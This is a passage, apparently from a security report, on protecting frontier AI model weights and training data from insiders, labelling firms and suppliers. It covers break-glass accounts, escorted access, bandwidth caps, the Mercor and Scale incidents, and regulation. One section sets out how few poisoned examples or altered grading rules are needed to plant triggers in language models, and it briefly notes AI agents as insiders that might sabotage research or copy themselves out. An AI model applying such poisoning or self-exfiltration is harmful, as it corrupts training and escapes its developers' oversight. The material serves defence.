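If the approval system and the login servers both fail, nobody can get in to repair them. Operators therefore keep a few emergency accounts, called "break-glass" accounts.

An emergency account bypasses most of the protections. There may be no ticket, and nobody approves the access beforehand. The account usually covers every server, because nobody knows in advance which one will fail, and gives a full shell, because a menu can't cover unforeseen faults. If the network is down, the only log may be on the broken machine, where the administrator can edit it. The password keeps working until someone changes it. A dishonest administrator could even cause the emergency, for example by crashing the approval server and then volunteering to fix it.

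An operator can keep two-person control in an emergency by splitting the emergency account's key between two people. If the key is 73, the operator gives one person a random number below 97, such as 58, and the other person 15, because 58 + 15 = 73. (If the sum is over 96, they subtract 97.) Neither share alone rules out any possible key, so both people have to take part. The SL5 draft suggests cryptographic methods of this kind for operations on the most sensitive weights. Alerting a third person whenever someone uses the account, and changing the key afterwards, would reduce some of the remaining risk.

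NIST warns that waiting for a second person may be dangerous when public safety requires an immediate response. This is less of a problem in a data centre, because whoever deals with a fire or a cooling failure usually needs to cut the power, which doesn't require access to any data.

Emergency access also has to be rare. A large cluster may have dozens of interruptions a day, and if staff treat each one as an emergency, they will rarely follow the normal procedure. Training software restarts most jobs by itself, so if an emergency account is used every week, people are probably avoiding the approval queue.

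### Microsoft's digital escorts

In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain the US Defense Department's cloud systems for nearly a decade. The systems held data just below the classified level, including material that directly supports military operations. The department required people who handled such data to be US citizens, US nationals or permanent residents, and many of Microsoft's engineers were not.

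Microsoft used "digital escorts", people in the US with security clearances, to enter commands into the government's system for engineers abroad. An engineer filed a ticket, an escort picked it up, and the two met in a video call where the engineer sent the commands. One staffing company had about 50 escorts, who handled hundreds of these sessions a month with engineers in China. It advertised the job from $18 an hour, with a clearance as the main requirement and technical skills as "nice to have".

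Like the repair of server 3,108, this arrangement had a ticket, a second person and a record of the session, but the escorts often couldn't tell what the commands did. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, told ProPublica that if a script called "fix_servers.sh" did something malicious, the escorts "would have no idea". One escort expected someone to catch a malicious update eventually, but didn't know whether that would happen before it did damage.

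Microsoft said its global staff had no direct access to customers' data or systems, and that escorts received training in protecting data and preventing harm. It also cited automated code reviews and an internal review called Lockbox, in which a Microsoft employee in the US checks whether a request is safe, but gave no details of how Lockbox worked. Erickson thought engineers could disrupt only a limited range of systems, and Pradeep Nair, a former vice president who helped develop the model, called the remaining risk minimal. Cost was part of the reason for the arrangement, as Indy Crowley, who presented it to officials for Microsoft, said hiring enough US citizens to do the work directly would have made the move to the cloud too expensive for the government.

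There is no public evidence that an engineer used an escort to attack the government, but this is only weak reassurance because the escorts were the people best placed to notice an attack.

Microsoft also said it had told the government about the arrangement. ProPublica obtained the security plan that the company submitted in February 2025. About two-thirds of the way through its 125 pages, the plan described "escorted access" for staff without background screening. It didn't mention China or foreign engineers, or that a staffing company might employ the escorts. The department's IT agency accepted the plan. Microsoft had shown the process to the outside firm it paid to assess its security, but not directly to federal officials.

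Within days of the first report, Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for the Defense Department, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that foreign engineers from any country should never have access to its systems. But in August the department told ProPublica that escorted foreign engineers might be an acceptable risk, depending on their country, if they could view the systems but not operate them. That month it also sent Microsoft a letter of concern, opened an investigation into the engineers in China and ordered an outside audit, according to ProPublica. At the end of December the department still wouldn't say how far the investigation and audit had progressed.

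ProPublica reported that new rules in September limited cloud providers to staff from "non-adversarial countries" and required escorts to be technically qualified in the system they were giving access to. Logs must identify the escort, the foreign worker and the worker's country, and record the commands and changed settings. In December a defence law made the ban statutory. According to ProPublica, the law bars people based in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from both direct and indirect access, which should rule out dictating commands to an escort. GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* instead describes a ban on citizens of those countries, which would also affect a Chinese citizen who works in Seattle.

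The requirement for qualified escorts is the most important of these changes for AI clusters. An escort who understands the commands can stop harmful ones whoever issues them, while a ban on engineers from four countries doesn't help against a bribed engineer from another country. Before Microsoft created its digital escorts, NIST had already recommended that anyone escorting uncleared or foreign maintenance staff on site be technically qualified as well as cleared.

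AI developers could easily repeat Microsoft's mistake, because when a new accelerator fails in an unfamiliar way, the maker's engineer may know more about its firmware than anyone on site. An operator can train a few of its own people to that level, which is expensive, or ask a second engineer at the maker to review the commands, which doesn't help if the maker is the suspect. A fixed menu of commands is cheaper because experts have to judge each command only once, in advance, leaving the escort little to judge. The menu won't cover unfamiliar faults, so operators will still need some competent escorts.

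### Five levels of staff

In their SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues sort all staff into five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, by how close they get to the most valuable models and the systems that protect them.

| Level | What staff agree to | Examples of checks |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | A standard confidentiality agreement and monitoring | Periodic criminal-record checks and account audits |
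| SenL-3 | Also to report foreign contacts and limit second jobs | Closer monitoring |
| SenL-4 | Also to give notice of travel and accept two-person approval | Interviews with the person and their references |
| SenL-5, custodians of the weights | Also to follow special procedures and restrictions after leaving | The same interviews, and intensive monitoring of their work on sensitive systems |

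Under the draft, companies rescreen staff every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Two people must approve each operation on the weights, and at least one must be a SenL-5 custodian.

Only custodians may enter the shielded hardware rooms unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times. A custodian must accompany everyone else, including vendors' technicians. If 21 repairs a day took two hours each and two custodians watched each technician, the escorting would take 84 custodian-hours a day, which is more than ten full shifts. The draft rules out remote support because it forbids any connection from this network to the outside. The escort rule requires a level of vetting but no technical skill, so a company could comply fully and still have escorts who don't understand what they see.

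Vetting starts with a long disclosure form modelled on the SF-86, which the US government uses for security clearances. A private company can check the answers only against sources it can lawfully use, such as former employers and court records. It can't search an intelligence agency's files to see whether a candidate's business partner works for a foreign intelligence service. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting inherently limited and doubt that it is enough against the strongest states. They suggest companies may need government help, perhaps through classified contracts or new legislation. They also leave open how to screen foreign citizens to an equivalent standard, and how much monitoring the privacy laws of California and Illinois allow. The answer for California affects several leading AI developers, which have their headquarters there.

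Vetting also takes time. The SL5 Task Force says in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that it wants American AI developers to be able to switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. A developer that started recruiting and vetting its custodians on the day it decided would probably miss that target.

Some of the newest administrators are AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, and disclosure forms can't be used for them. Guo and Tomlinson count these agents among a data centre's insiders because they act autonomously. The SL5 draft likewise treats models that might sabotage research or copy themselves out as a distinct kind of insider threat, though it doesn't yet include measures specific to them. Most of the steps in the repair would still work if an agent did it. The agent's rights can expire, it can be given a short menu of commands, and those commands can go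 into the same log. The second approval is harder to keep meaningful, because if one copy of a model approves another copy's request, both may share the same flaw or follow the same planted instruction. Guo and Tomlinson want a human to give final approval for critical actions, such as putting a new model into service.

### A cap on what can leave

If vetting and approval both fail, the SL5 draft's hardware cap on outgoing data may still stop the thief. The cap applies to every sender, so a stolen administrator's password shouldn't help. The 185 days given earlier for copying out 2 terabytes at 1 megabit per second come from this calculation:

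$$\frac{2 \times 10^{12}\ \text{bytes} \times 8\ \text{bits per byte}}{10^{6}\ \text{bits per second}} = 1.6 \times 10^{7}\ \text{seconds} \approx 185\ \text{days}$$

That assumes the thief gets the whole connection and sends the file as it is. In practice the thief has to share the connection with legitimate traffic and avoid notice. A thief who uses only a tenth of the connection needs about five years to send the file.

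Compression makes a cap on outgoing data less effective. A model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes when stored as 16-bit numbers. Engineers often reduce weights to 4 bits to make a model cheaper to run, usually with a modest loss of quality, and a thief could do the same before sending them. A thief with enough computing power might accept a much worse copy and repair part of the damage with further training. The cap should therefore be based on the smallest copy worth stealing, though nobody can know its size exactly.

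| What leaves | Size | Time at 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 2 terabytes | 185 days |
| Weights reduced to 4 bits | 500 gigabytes | 46 days |
| Weights compressed 20 times | 100 gigabytes | 9 days |
| Training code | 50 megabytes | 7 minutes |
| One page about a training method | 3 kilobytes | 0.02 seconds |
| A secret signing key | 256 bytes | 0.002 seconds |

The last three rows show that the cap protects little besides the weights. Methods and keys need other defences, and a key is safest inside a device that never releases it. If a developer keeps the same model at two sites, each with its own cap, a thief with access to both can copy half the weights from each and finish in half the time.

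A low cap also restricts legitimate work. One megabit per second carries roughly 30,000 tokens per second, enough for about 600 people each receiving an answer at 50 tokens per second. A developer might run its internal research within that limit, but not a public service with millions of users. If the developer raised the cap to 1 gigabit per second to serve those users, the full weights could be copied out in less than four and a half hours. The draft focuses mainly on internal research and suggests saving capacity by processing results before they leave, for instance by removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers. It does not specify what the cap should be.

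The cap also helps limit what support contractors can send off site. The maker may ask for a copy of the GPU's memory after a crash, but sending the 80 gigabytes of an H100 would take more than seven days, so the engineer has to examine the data on site or work from a short error report. The draft allows larger transfers on encrypted drives, but whoever carries them needs vetting and an escort too.

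### The cloud provider's staff as attackers

Some AI developers already use milder versions of these controls. When Anthropic introduced its "ASL-3" security standard in May 2025, it said that access to model weights required two people's authorisation and that it had begun to limit outgoing bandwidth. In its 2024 proposals for securing AI infrastructure, OpenAI called for two-person rules in data centres and a ban on carrying storage devices in or out, and named insiders there as a threat. Google trains its models mostly in its own data centres, so it faces this threat from its own employees.

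Anthropic's policy has caused the most public argument. In the version in force in May 2025, the company promised protection against corporate espionage teams, but not against states that specifically targeted it. About a week before the standard took effect, Anthropic also excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the promise. Ryan Greenblatt of the research group Redwood Research criticised this as a late weakening, because it left out employees with access to the systems that process the weights.

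Later that year Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, applied the policy to cloud providers. Anthropic's models run in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and other companies. Habryka argued that an espionage team at one of these companies would have physical access to the machines. Anthropic probably couldn't withstand such a team, he said, and was therefore probably breaking its own commitment. Jason Clinton, a security chief at Anthropic, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections without exception in every environment where it deployed its models, including the cloud. He declined to discuss particular partners.

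Habryka's reading of the wording seems fair to me on physical access, because the commercial protections that keep an operator out can fail against someone with time alone at the server. Theft by the cloud company itself seems less likely, since Amazon and Google have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, and a cloud company caught stealing from one customer would lose many others. I find it easier to imagine a bribed technician, or a government putting pressure on the provider. Clinton replied that the protections apply in the cloud but didn't say what they are, so the reply doesn't settle what would happen in either case.

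## What do labelling firms see, and how is that limited?

The developer has to share some secrets with labelling workers, because nobody can grade a model's answer without seeing it and knowing what the developer wants. Tickets and expiring passwords don't restrict these workers, because they never log in to a training server. The labelling firm often works for several competing developers at the same time.

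### What the workers do

When a model learns to program, a computer can check whether its code runs. Financial analyses and advertisements have no such test, so AI companies pay professionals to write tests for them, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature about these workers. One worker, who goes by Katya, joined several hundred people on a project run by the American firm Mercor. They wrote questions that a chatbot's users might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed it. In her next job, Katya graded conversations between a chatbot and what seemed to be real users, many of them practising English in Malaysia and Vietnam.

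Other workers look for a model's weak points. Mercor's doctors, lawyers and scientists write problems hard enough to make the model fail, then correct its answer, as Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* reports. Some firms also build test environments, such as an imitation office mailbox with a task to complete and a program that checks the result.

### What one task gives away

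Suppose a developer wants its model to give better medical advice, and a doctor at a labelling firm writes this question: "I take warfarin, and my dentist has prescribed metronidazole for a week. Is that safe?" Warfarin prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic metronidazole can strengthen its effect enough to cause dangerous bleeding. The doctor writes five grading rules and applies them to two of the model's replies.

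| Grading rule | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that the combination can cause bleeding | +5 | 5 | 5 |
| Tells the patient to call the prescriber before the first dose | +3 | 3 | 0 |
| Lists signs of bleeding to watch for | +2 | 2 | 0 |
| Tells the patient to stop taking warfarin without asking anyone | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| Is longer than 200 words | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Total | | 8 | 1 |

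The developer can now use the rules without the doctor. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, the model writes many replies to the same question, a second model scores them with the rules, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Someone who steals the question and the rules can train a different model this way without the first model's weights.

The doctor learns what the developer wants from this answer and sees two replies from a model that may not be public yet. The penalty for length suggests that the developer finds its model too wordy. The doctor may not know who the developer is, because Katya's managers called it only "the client".

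The firm sees the whole project. Suppose it contains 20,000 such tasks of three hours each. At $111 an hour, Mercor's average pay according to Dagens PS, the wages come to about $6.7 million. A competitor who learned this would know how much the developer is investing in medicine, and one who also got the tasks would save the $6.7 million. The firm can also follow the developer's progress. If the developer drops the rule about signs of bleeding, its model probably lists them reliably now.

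Only the developer knows which tasks it used in training, what other data it mixed them with and whether the model improved, so someone who steals the labelling firm's data gets only part of the method. But the developer knows little about the workers and can't easily tell whether the doctor wrote the rules or had another company's chatbot write them.

### The break-in at Mercor

Mercor's customers in early 2026 included Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The attack on Mercor began with LiteLLM, a free software library that connects programs to AI services. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), a group called TeamPCP tampered with a popular security scanner to steal a LiteLLM maintainer's credentials, then used them to publish two malicious versions of the library. These versions were available for about 40 minutes and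 collected passwords and cloud keys from the machines that installed them.

Mercor confirmed in its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), sent to affected workers in June, that the malware had let an intruder into some of its systems between 24 and 30 March, and that the intruder had downloaded data. The Next Web dates the malicious versions to 27 March, which is too late for an intrusion that began on 24 March.

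Mercor first confirmed the incident at the start of April, saying it was one of thousands of affected companies. By then the extortion group Lapsus$, which had stolen data from Nvidia in 2022, claimed to have Mercor's data. Smalley reported in *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* that the group claimed to have hundreds of gigabytes. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that it claimed to have up to four terabytes, including source code and database records. Lapsus$ published samples that appeared to include workplace chat messages, internal tickets and two videos of workers talking to Mercor's AI systems. Mercor didn't answer Nolan's questions about these claims.

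*Mercor Data Breach*, a page by the law firm Hausfeld, cites more detailed figures from a court complaint: about 3 terabytes of video and identity documents, 939 gigabytes of source code and internal data, and 211 gigabytes of candidates' records. But the complaint's figures come from public reports, so they don't independently confirm what Lapsus$ said.

The AI companies were most worried about their training methods. WIRED reported that details of these might have been stolen, and The Next Web's summary of that report lists rules for choosing data, labelling instructions and training strategies among the possible losses. Chat messages and tickets could easily contain such material, but nobody has shown publicly that they did.

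Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI investigated but kept its current projects going, and Anthropic made no public comment. The first workers sued on 1 April, according to HR Dive. Three weeks later there were at least seven class actions, according to a Wall Street Journal article cited in PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). The plaintiffs say the breach exposed interview recordings, facial data and screenshots of workers' computers. They also accuse Mercor of sharing data from its monitoring of those computers with clients. Mercor disputes the claims and calls them speculative.

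On 25 June, Mercor (2026) published the results of an investigation with outside experts. It said the breach had affected sensitive information about only a "very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts, and had also had a very limited effect on customer information because many customers use their own platforms. It didn't say how much data the intruder took or which customers were affected. Mercor added that all frontier laboratories had increased their work with it in recent months. But teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that Meta has ended its work with the firm. The two accounts seem to conflict, unless Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier laboratory.

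The breach doesn't seem to have hurt Mercor's business much. Its annualised gross revenue passed $2 billion in June, four months after passing $1 billion. In July it was in talks with investors at a $20 billion valuation, twice that of the previous October (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*). Mercor's chief executive says AI laboratories want three to four times as many experts as it can supply. If that's right, a developer that leaves over poor security may struggle to replace the experts it loses.

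### Open documents and a new owner at Scale AI

Scale AI, an older and larger labelling firm, had two unrelated problems in June 2025, and neither involved a break-in.

Business Insider found thousands of pages of Scale's project material for Google, Meta and xAI in 85 Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Some were marked confidential. Google's instructions described where its chatbot, then called Bard, had trouble with complex questions. Anyone with the link could also edit some of the documents, so an outsider could have changed what workers were told to do. Scale said it had turned off public sharing and was investigating. Business Insider found no sign that anyone had misused the files.

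The open links were convenient because the workforce changes constantly. A link that works for everybody saves supervisors from granting access to thousands of temporary workers one by one and removing it when the project ends.

The other problem was that Meta bought 49% of Scale for $14.3 billion, according to Sacra's *Meta stake triggers Scale client exodus*, and hired its chief executive. Google had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale that year before it pulled back. The same month, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (Metz, 2025) reported that OpenAI was leaving too, though OpenAI said it had been reducing this work for months before the deal. Scale said it would stay independent and keep protecting its customers' data, and there is no public evidence that Meta obtained any of its competitors' material.

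Better security at Scale could have kept the documents private, but customers would still have had a reason to leave. Scale's managers and engineers were entitled to know the customers' instructions, and they still knew them after Meta bought its stake, so leaving Scale protected only future projects.

A labelling firm can also take on clients that its existing clients distrust. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia and look for customers there, including Chinese AI developers, according to two unnamed people cited in The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

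### Which controls would have helped?

Developers can limit what a labelling firm holds, though most of the ways to do so make the data a little worse.

| Control | Mercor's break-in | Scale's open documents | Scale's new owner | Cost in data quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep tasks in the developer's own tools | Much less to steal | Helps if the instructions are there too | Less to pass on | The firm's reviewers see less and catch fewer errors |
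| Log and limit access to the model | Little help | No help | Harder to collect replies in bulk | Experts get fewer attempts to make the model fail |
| Use code names | Little help | Little help | No help | Workers may misjudge what the product's users want |
| Split work between firms | Limits the loss to one share | Limits the loss to one share | Limits the loss to one share | Firms apply the same rules differently |
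| Mark each copy of a document | Might show where a leak began | No help if everyone uses one copy | No help | Different wording can change the grades |
| Delete material after each project | Less to steal | Fewer old documents online | Less to pass on | Reviewers lose earlier examples to compare with |
| Audit the firm | Might find careless software updates | Would probably find the links | No help | Almost none |

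Developer-hosted tools would probably have made the most difference at Mercor. The best evidence is Mercor's own explanation for the small effect on its customers, though Mercor has an interest in calling the effect small. But if the labelling firm's software takes screenshots while a worker uses a developer's tool, the instructions still end up on the firm's servers. Katya had to install monitoring software on her computer, and the lawsuits allege that the stolen data included screenshots. A developer that hosts its own tools therefore has to forbid such monitoring or do it itself.

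Limiting how many replies each worker can request from the model works better against one worker than against the firm. In 2023, researchers at Stanford used 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model to train a small model, Alpaca, to imitate it. A worker who may request 40 replies a day would need 1,300 working days, or more than five years, to collect that many. A firm with 5,000 such workers receives 200,000 replies every day. The developer can stop the firm from collecting them only by keeping the replies off the firm's systems, and even then the firm could pay workers to copy them. A limit also makes the work harder, because an expert trying to find a problem the model can't solve may need dozens of attempts, and one who runs out will hand in an easier problem.

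Code names are cheap, but a worker can sometimes identify the client by asking the chatbot who made it.

Splitting a project between firms also protects less than it seems to, because the same people work for several firms. A screenwriter who described her experience in Longreads (2026) worked on seven projects through four platforms between February and April 2026. If one developer had split a project between those four platforms, she could have seen every part of it. She also typed grading rules into Airtable, an online database service, so that company can see them too.

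The developer marks documents by giving each worker a slightly different copy. If a document has 12 places where it can use either of two equivalent phrases, the developer can make 2¹², or 4,096, different copies and identify the source of a leaked page. This mainly deters people who forward documents, because a worker who retypes the instructions in their own words removes the mark. The paired phrases must also mean the same thing, since workers told to "penalise long answers" would give different grades from workers told to "penalise needlessly long answers".

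The labelling firm has to delete a developer's files at the end of each project, because the developer may not get another chance to have them deleted. *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that Sama, a labelling firm, is liquidating its assets. A developer whose instructions are still on a bankrupt firm's servers has to hope that the liquidator wipes them. If a firm has worked steadily for a developer for two years and deletes each file after two months, a thief finds about a twelfth of the material. The developer can't verify that the firm has deleted every backup, which is another reason for the developer to keep the files on its own systems.

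An auditor could have found Scale's open documents in an afternoon by trying the links in a browser that wasn't logged in. Mercor's weakness was harder to spot, but an auditor could have asked how quickly the firm installs new versions of outside software. A firm that waits a week before installing routine updates would not have installed malicious versions that were online for 40 minutes. Urgent security fixes can't wait that long, so someone has to decide which updates are urgent.

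A developer's best first investments seem to be hosting the labelling tools itself and deleting any data left with the firm, because these measures limit the damage from a break-in, a carelessly shared link or a change in the firm's ownership.

### Poisoned data from a supplier

A labelling firm also sends data back, and a dishonest worker needs few examples to hide a trigger in a model. In October 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights on text that included poisoned documents, which were meant to make them produce gibberish when a trigger phrase appeared. About 250 poisoned documents were enough for every size of model, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training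 text.

If the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs stays roughly constant as the dataset grows, a larger dataset gives no protection. The researchers, like most people in the field, had expected an attacker to need a fixed percentage of the data. They didn't show that the number stays constant for the much larger frontier models or for behaviour more complicated than producing gibberish.

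Labelling firms mostly supply data for fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage of training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The same researchers found a similar pattern in fine-tuning. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, 50 to 90 poisoned examples usually made the model obey harmful requests that contained the trigger. A worker who completes 12 three-hour tasks a week could write that many in four to eight weeks if the project lasts that long, but some projects end sooner. For example, Mercor's client cancelled Katya's first project within days.

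Poisoning the rankings of a model's replies appears to be harder. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), Rando and Tramèr had to poison about 5% of the rankings for the trigger to survive the whole training process. In a project of 20,000 tasks, that would be 1,000 tasks, which would take one person about 83 weeks. Twenty workers could do it in a month, and so could anyone who can edit the firm's database.

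Grading rules are a more efficient target for an attacker than single examples, because the developer may apply one rule to thousands of replies. Suppose someone changes the −4 in the warfarin task to +4. Reply B, which tells the patient to stop taking a vital medicine, now scores 9 instead of 1, higher than the safe reply's 8. Training then makes the dangerous advice more likely. The developer should review changes to general grading rules as carefully as changes to its code.

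An intruder at the labelling firm could make such a change too. Mercor has reported only that its intruder downloaded data, and nothing public suggests that anyone altered any. A digital signature on the finished dataset wouldn't reveal an earlier change, because the firm would sign whatever was in its database. If workers enter their answers directly into tools hosted by the developer, the data never passes through the firm's systems, which protects it against sabotage as well as theft.

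The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires developers to quarantine all outside data on an isolated staging system until it has passed an automated check and a human review. They concede that reliably detecting tampered data is an unsolved research problem and that the best available methods aren't good enough against a sophisticated attacker. The draft calls for investment in better detection and lists as an open question whether the necessary breakthroughs will ever come. Thiergart and colleagues also warn that an attacker might tamper with training data and software together, so that each makes the other more harmful.

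Even an imperfect check can help if the developer records who wrote each example. Suppose 90 of the 20,000 examples are poisoned, and the automated check flags 70% of the poisoned examples and 1% of the harmless ones. It would flag 63 poisoned examples and about 200 harmless ones, leaving 27 poisoned examples, which may be too few for the attack to work. An attacker who expects the check could submit 300 poisoned examples so that 90 get through. But human reviewers would then find 210 suspicious examples from the same few accounts, and the developer could discard everything else from those accounts.

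The 70% figure is optimistic against a skilled attacker, who could test the examples against common filters before submitting them. The human reviewers may not do better. At ten minutes each, 20,000 examples take more than 3,300 hours to review, and an answer about warfarin that contains an unusual but harmless phrase looks like any other answer. A developer that hires the reviewers through the same labelling firm is also relying on the firm to check its own work.

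## What do standards, laws and contracts require of suppliers?

A developer that can't check a supplier's work can still oblige the supplier to do it properly, but that takes a law or a contract. Most of what governments and research groups have published on securing AI hardware is advice, which a chip maker or labelling firm may ignore until a customer's contract requires it.

### How advice becomes a duty

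NIST's main catalogue of security measures, SP 800-53, leaves blanks for each organisation to fill in. One entry requires the organisation to identify and authenticate devices before they connect, with a blank for which devices this covers. A document that fills in these blanks for one kind of system is called an overlay. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues is an overlay, and it fills this blank with the accelerators that handle the model's weights.

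Federal agencies have to follow the catalogue, while private companies can choose whether to, unless they are federal contractors. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that federal procurement rules require contractors to implement SP 800-53. Some procurements also require SP 800-161, NIST's guide to managing supplier risks. A cloud provider with Pentagon contracts may therefore have to follow both documents, but a labelling firm that works only for private AI developers doesn't have to follow either.

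SP 800-161 covers questions such as who an organisation's suppliers are, how much damage each could do and how to keep checking on them. Thiergart and colleagues take their hardware supply-chain rules directly from it, including lists of approved manufacturers and repeated assessments of each supplier.

NIST has also written an overlay for supercomputers and similar clusters, SP 800-234. It came out on 4 May 2026 and adapts 60 of the catalogue's measures, according to Cybersecurity News. Guo and Tomlinson built on it for their July 2026 draft, SP 800-239, which compares AI data centres with supercomputers and looks for gaps. The draft is voluntary for private companies, and Guo and Tomlinson describe it as groundwork for later guidelines. It leaves the supply chain and personnel to a "correlative initiative", so it doesn't yet give a developer much help in deciding what to demand of a foundry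 or a repairer. Public comments closed on 25 September 2026. Wiley Rein expects that the final text may be included in government contracts, as earlier NIST publications were.

The US National Security Agency and agencies from seven other countries have backed a broader guide, updated in March 2026 and published in New Zealand as NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*. Its few paragraphs on hardware recommend signed drivers and firmware, verified start-up, logging, and separate management networks with their own logins. The guide is more useful on contracts, where it suggests audit rights, limits on how a supplier may use the customer's data, and a duty to report incidents on discovery. Each organisation decides which measures to adopt.

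None of these texts was written for companies that train frontier models. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compared the most widely used security standards with the needs of a training cluster. It found that many of their measures are still useful, but that the standards have no common definition of a model's weights or saved copies as critical assets, and no common terms for events such as the theft of weights or the sabotage of a training run. So developers have to treat their clusters like ordinary data centres or invent their own rules.

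### The drafts for Levels 3 and 5

The SL5 Task Force, which began in March 2025, is trying to fill that gap for defences against the strongest attackers. A small core team works with about 100 specialists from AI laboratories, government and data-centre companies, and with a separate group of security executives. Lisa Thiergart, Yoav Tzfati, Peter Wagstaff, Luis Cosio, Philip Reiner and someone named only as Guy wrote version 0.1 of the draft, published in March 2026.

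The draft's provisional acknowledgements include OpenAI's security chief and a deputy security chief at Anthropic, though being listed doesn't imply endorsement. The authors say they also consulted chip providers, but the list includes nobody from Nvidia, AMD or TSMC, which would have to build much of what the authors ask for.

Version 0.1 covers only measures that take years to prepare, and later versions are supposed to add the rest. Besides the doubts about private vetting and about detecting poisoned data, Version 0.1 leaves open whether encrypted links between distant data centres can withstand attacks by a leading state. If they can't, large transfers between sites would have to travel on encrypted drives, which might rule out training one model at several sites. The document mentions a speculative workaround in which sites exchange their updates by drive once a day.

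Chip features are among the slow measures. If a developer wants the accelerator, instead of the host processor, to control who may read its memory, the designers have to add a circuit between the memory and everything that can request data from it, then simulate the design, lay it out and have it manufactured. Adding the circuit after the foundry has made its masks requires new masks and another round of testing. If this takes three years, an accelerator for 2029, the end of the task force's target period, needs the feature in its plans by 2026. A developer that asks in 2028 could get it in the next generation at the earliest. Protections that need only new firmware and drivers, like those of Ascend-CC, can be added later, but usually only if the maker agrees.

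RAND has worked on a standard for SL3, the first level that covers insiders. NIST (2026) listed a talk by RAND's Jair Aguirre, "RAND SL3 Standard", in the programme for its July workshop on AI data centres. Most developers could probably meet an SL3 standard sooner than an SL5 one, because it requires less. Neither RAND nor the task force can force anyone to adopt its work.

### A law for the Pentagon's suppliers

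U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) orders the Secretary of Defense to write a security framework for the AI systems the department acquires, and then to change the procurement rules so that its contractors have to follow it. The NDAA is the annual defence law, and this one took effect on 18 December 2025. The framework has to cover insiders, counterfeit parts, poisoned data, tampering and theft. Its strictest requirements should protect an AI system about as well as the government protects its national security systems.

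The section applies first to the Secretary and later to companies, but only those with a Defense Department contract to develop, deploy, store or host AI. A developer that sells the Pentagon a model would count, but a chip maker that sells accelerators to that developer doesn't clearly count. The section names source code, weights, methods, data and evaluation software for protection. It doesn't mention hardware, but the list isn't exhaustive, so the Pentagon could still include chips. A labelling firm hired by the developer has no contract with the department either, so the duty applies to it only if the developer passes the duty on.

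Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework. The Secretary had to update Congress on progress within 180 days, by 16 June 2026, and must weigh every requirement against the harm of slowing AI development. Where feasible, the framework should extend the department's existing certification scheme for contractors' cybersecurity. But on 13 July the Pentagon suspended the second phase of that scheme, which was due to start on 10 November, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. The law firm Freshfields expects AI contractors to respond as companies did to earlier defence cybersecurity rules, when some accepted the terms without doing the work and those that prepared early gained an advantage over competitors.

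### What a contract can do

Everyone else has to rely on private contracts. Here is how five common clauses might look in a developer's contracts:

| Clause | Possible wording | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Security requirements | Every server arrives with its debug ports locked and firmware from an agreed list | The supplier meets the wording and misses the purpose |
| Acceptance tests | The developer may reject a whole batch if one sampled server fails | The tests miss what nobody thought to test |
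| Audit rights | An auditor may visit the factory or repair shop at a day's notice | The supplier has a day to tidy up |
| Duties passed to subcontractors | The assembler puts the same terms in its own suppliers' contracts | The assembler doesn't enforce them |
| Breach notice | The supplier reports an intrusion within 24 hours of finding it | The supplier never finds it, or a government forbids it to tell |

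A developer that buys from a server maker normally has no contract with the plant that solders the boards, the freight company or the repairer's temporary staff. If one of them leaves a crate unguarded, the developer can complain only to the server maker. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want each supplier to pass the requirements on to its subcontractors. This gets harder with each tier, because every company in the chain has to ask for the terms and then check that they are met.

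A breach-notice clause needs to cover more than personal data. American states require companies to notify people whose personal data has leaked, including labelling workers. Those laws don't cover a developer's grading rules or an unreleased model's answers, even if they were in the same database. If the contract also defines a breach as the loss of personal data, the supplier may not have to tell the developer that they leaked. Until the industry agrees on terms for these events, a developer has to list them in the contract, namely the exposure of weights, saved copies, instructions, model outputs or signing keys, and any unexplained change to data.

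A contract also has to make cheating unprofitable. Suppose a repair company saves $300,000 a year by not screening its technicians. If the developer's auditor has a 10% chance of noticing and the penalty is $2 million, the expected penalty is

$$0.10 \times \$2{,}000{,}000 = \$200{,}000$$

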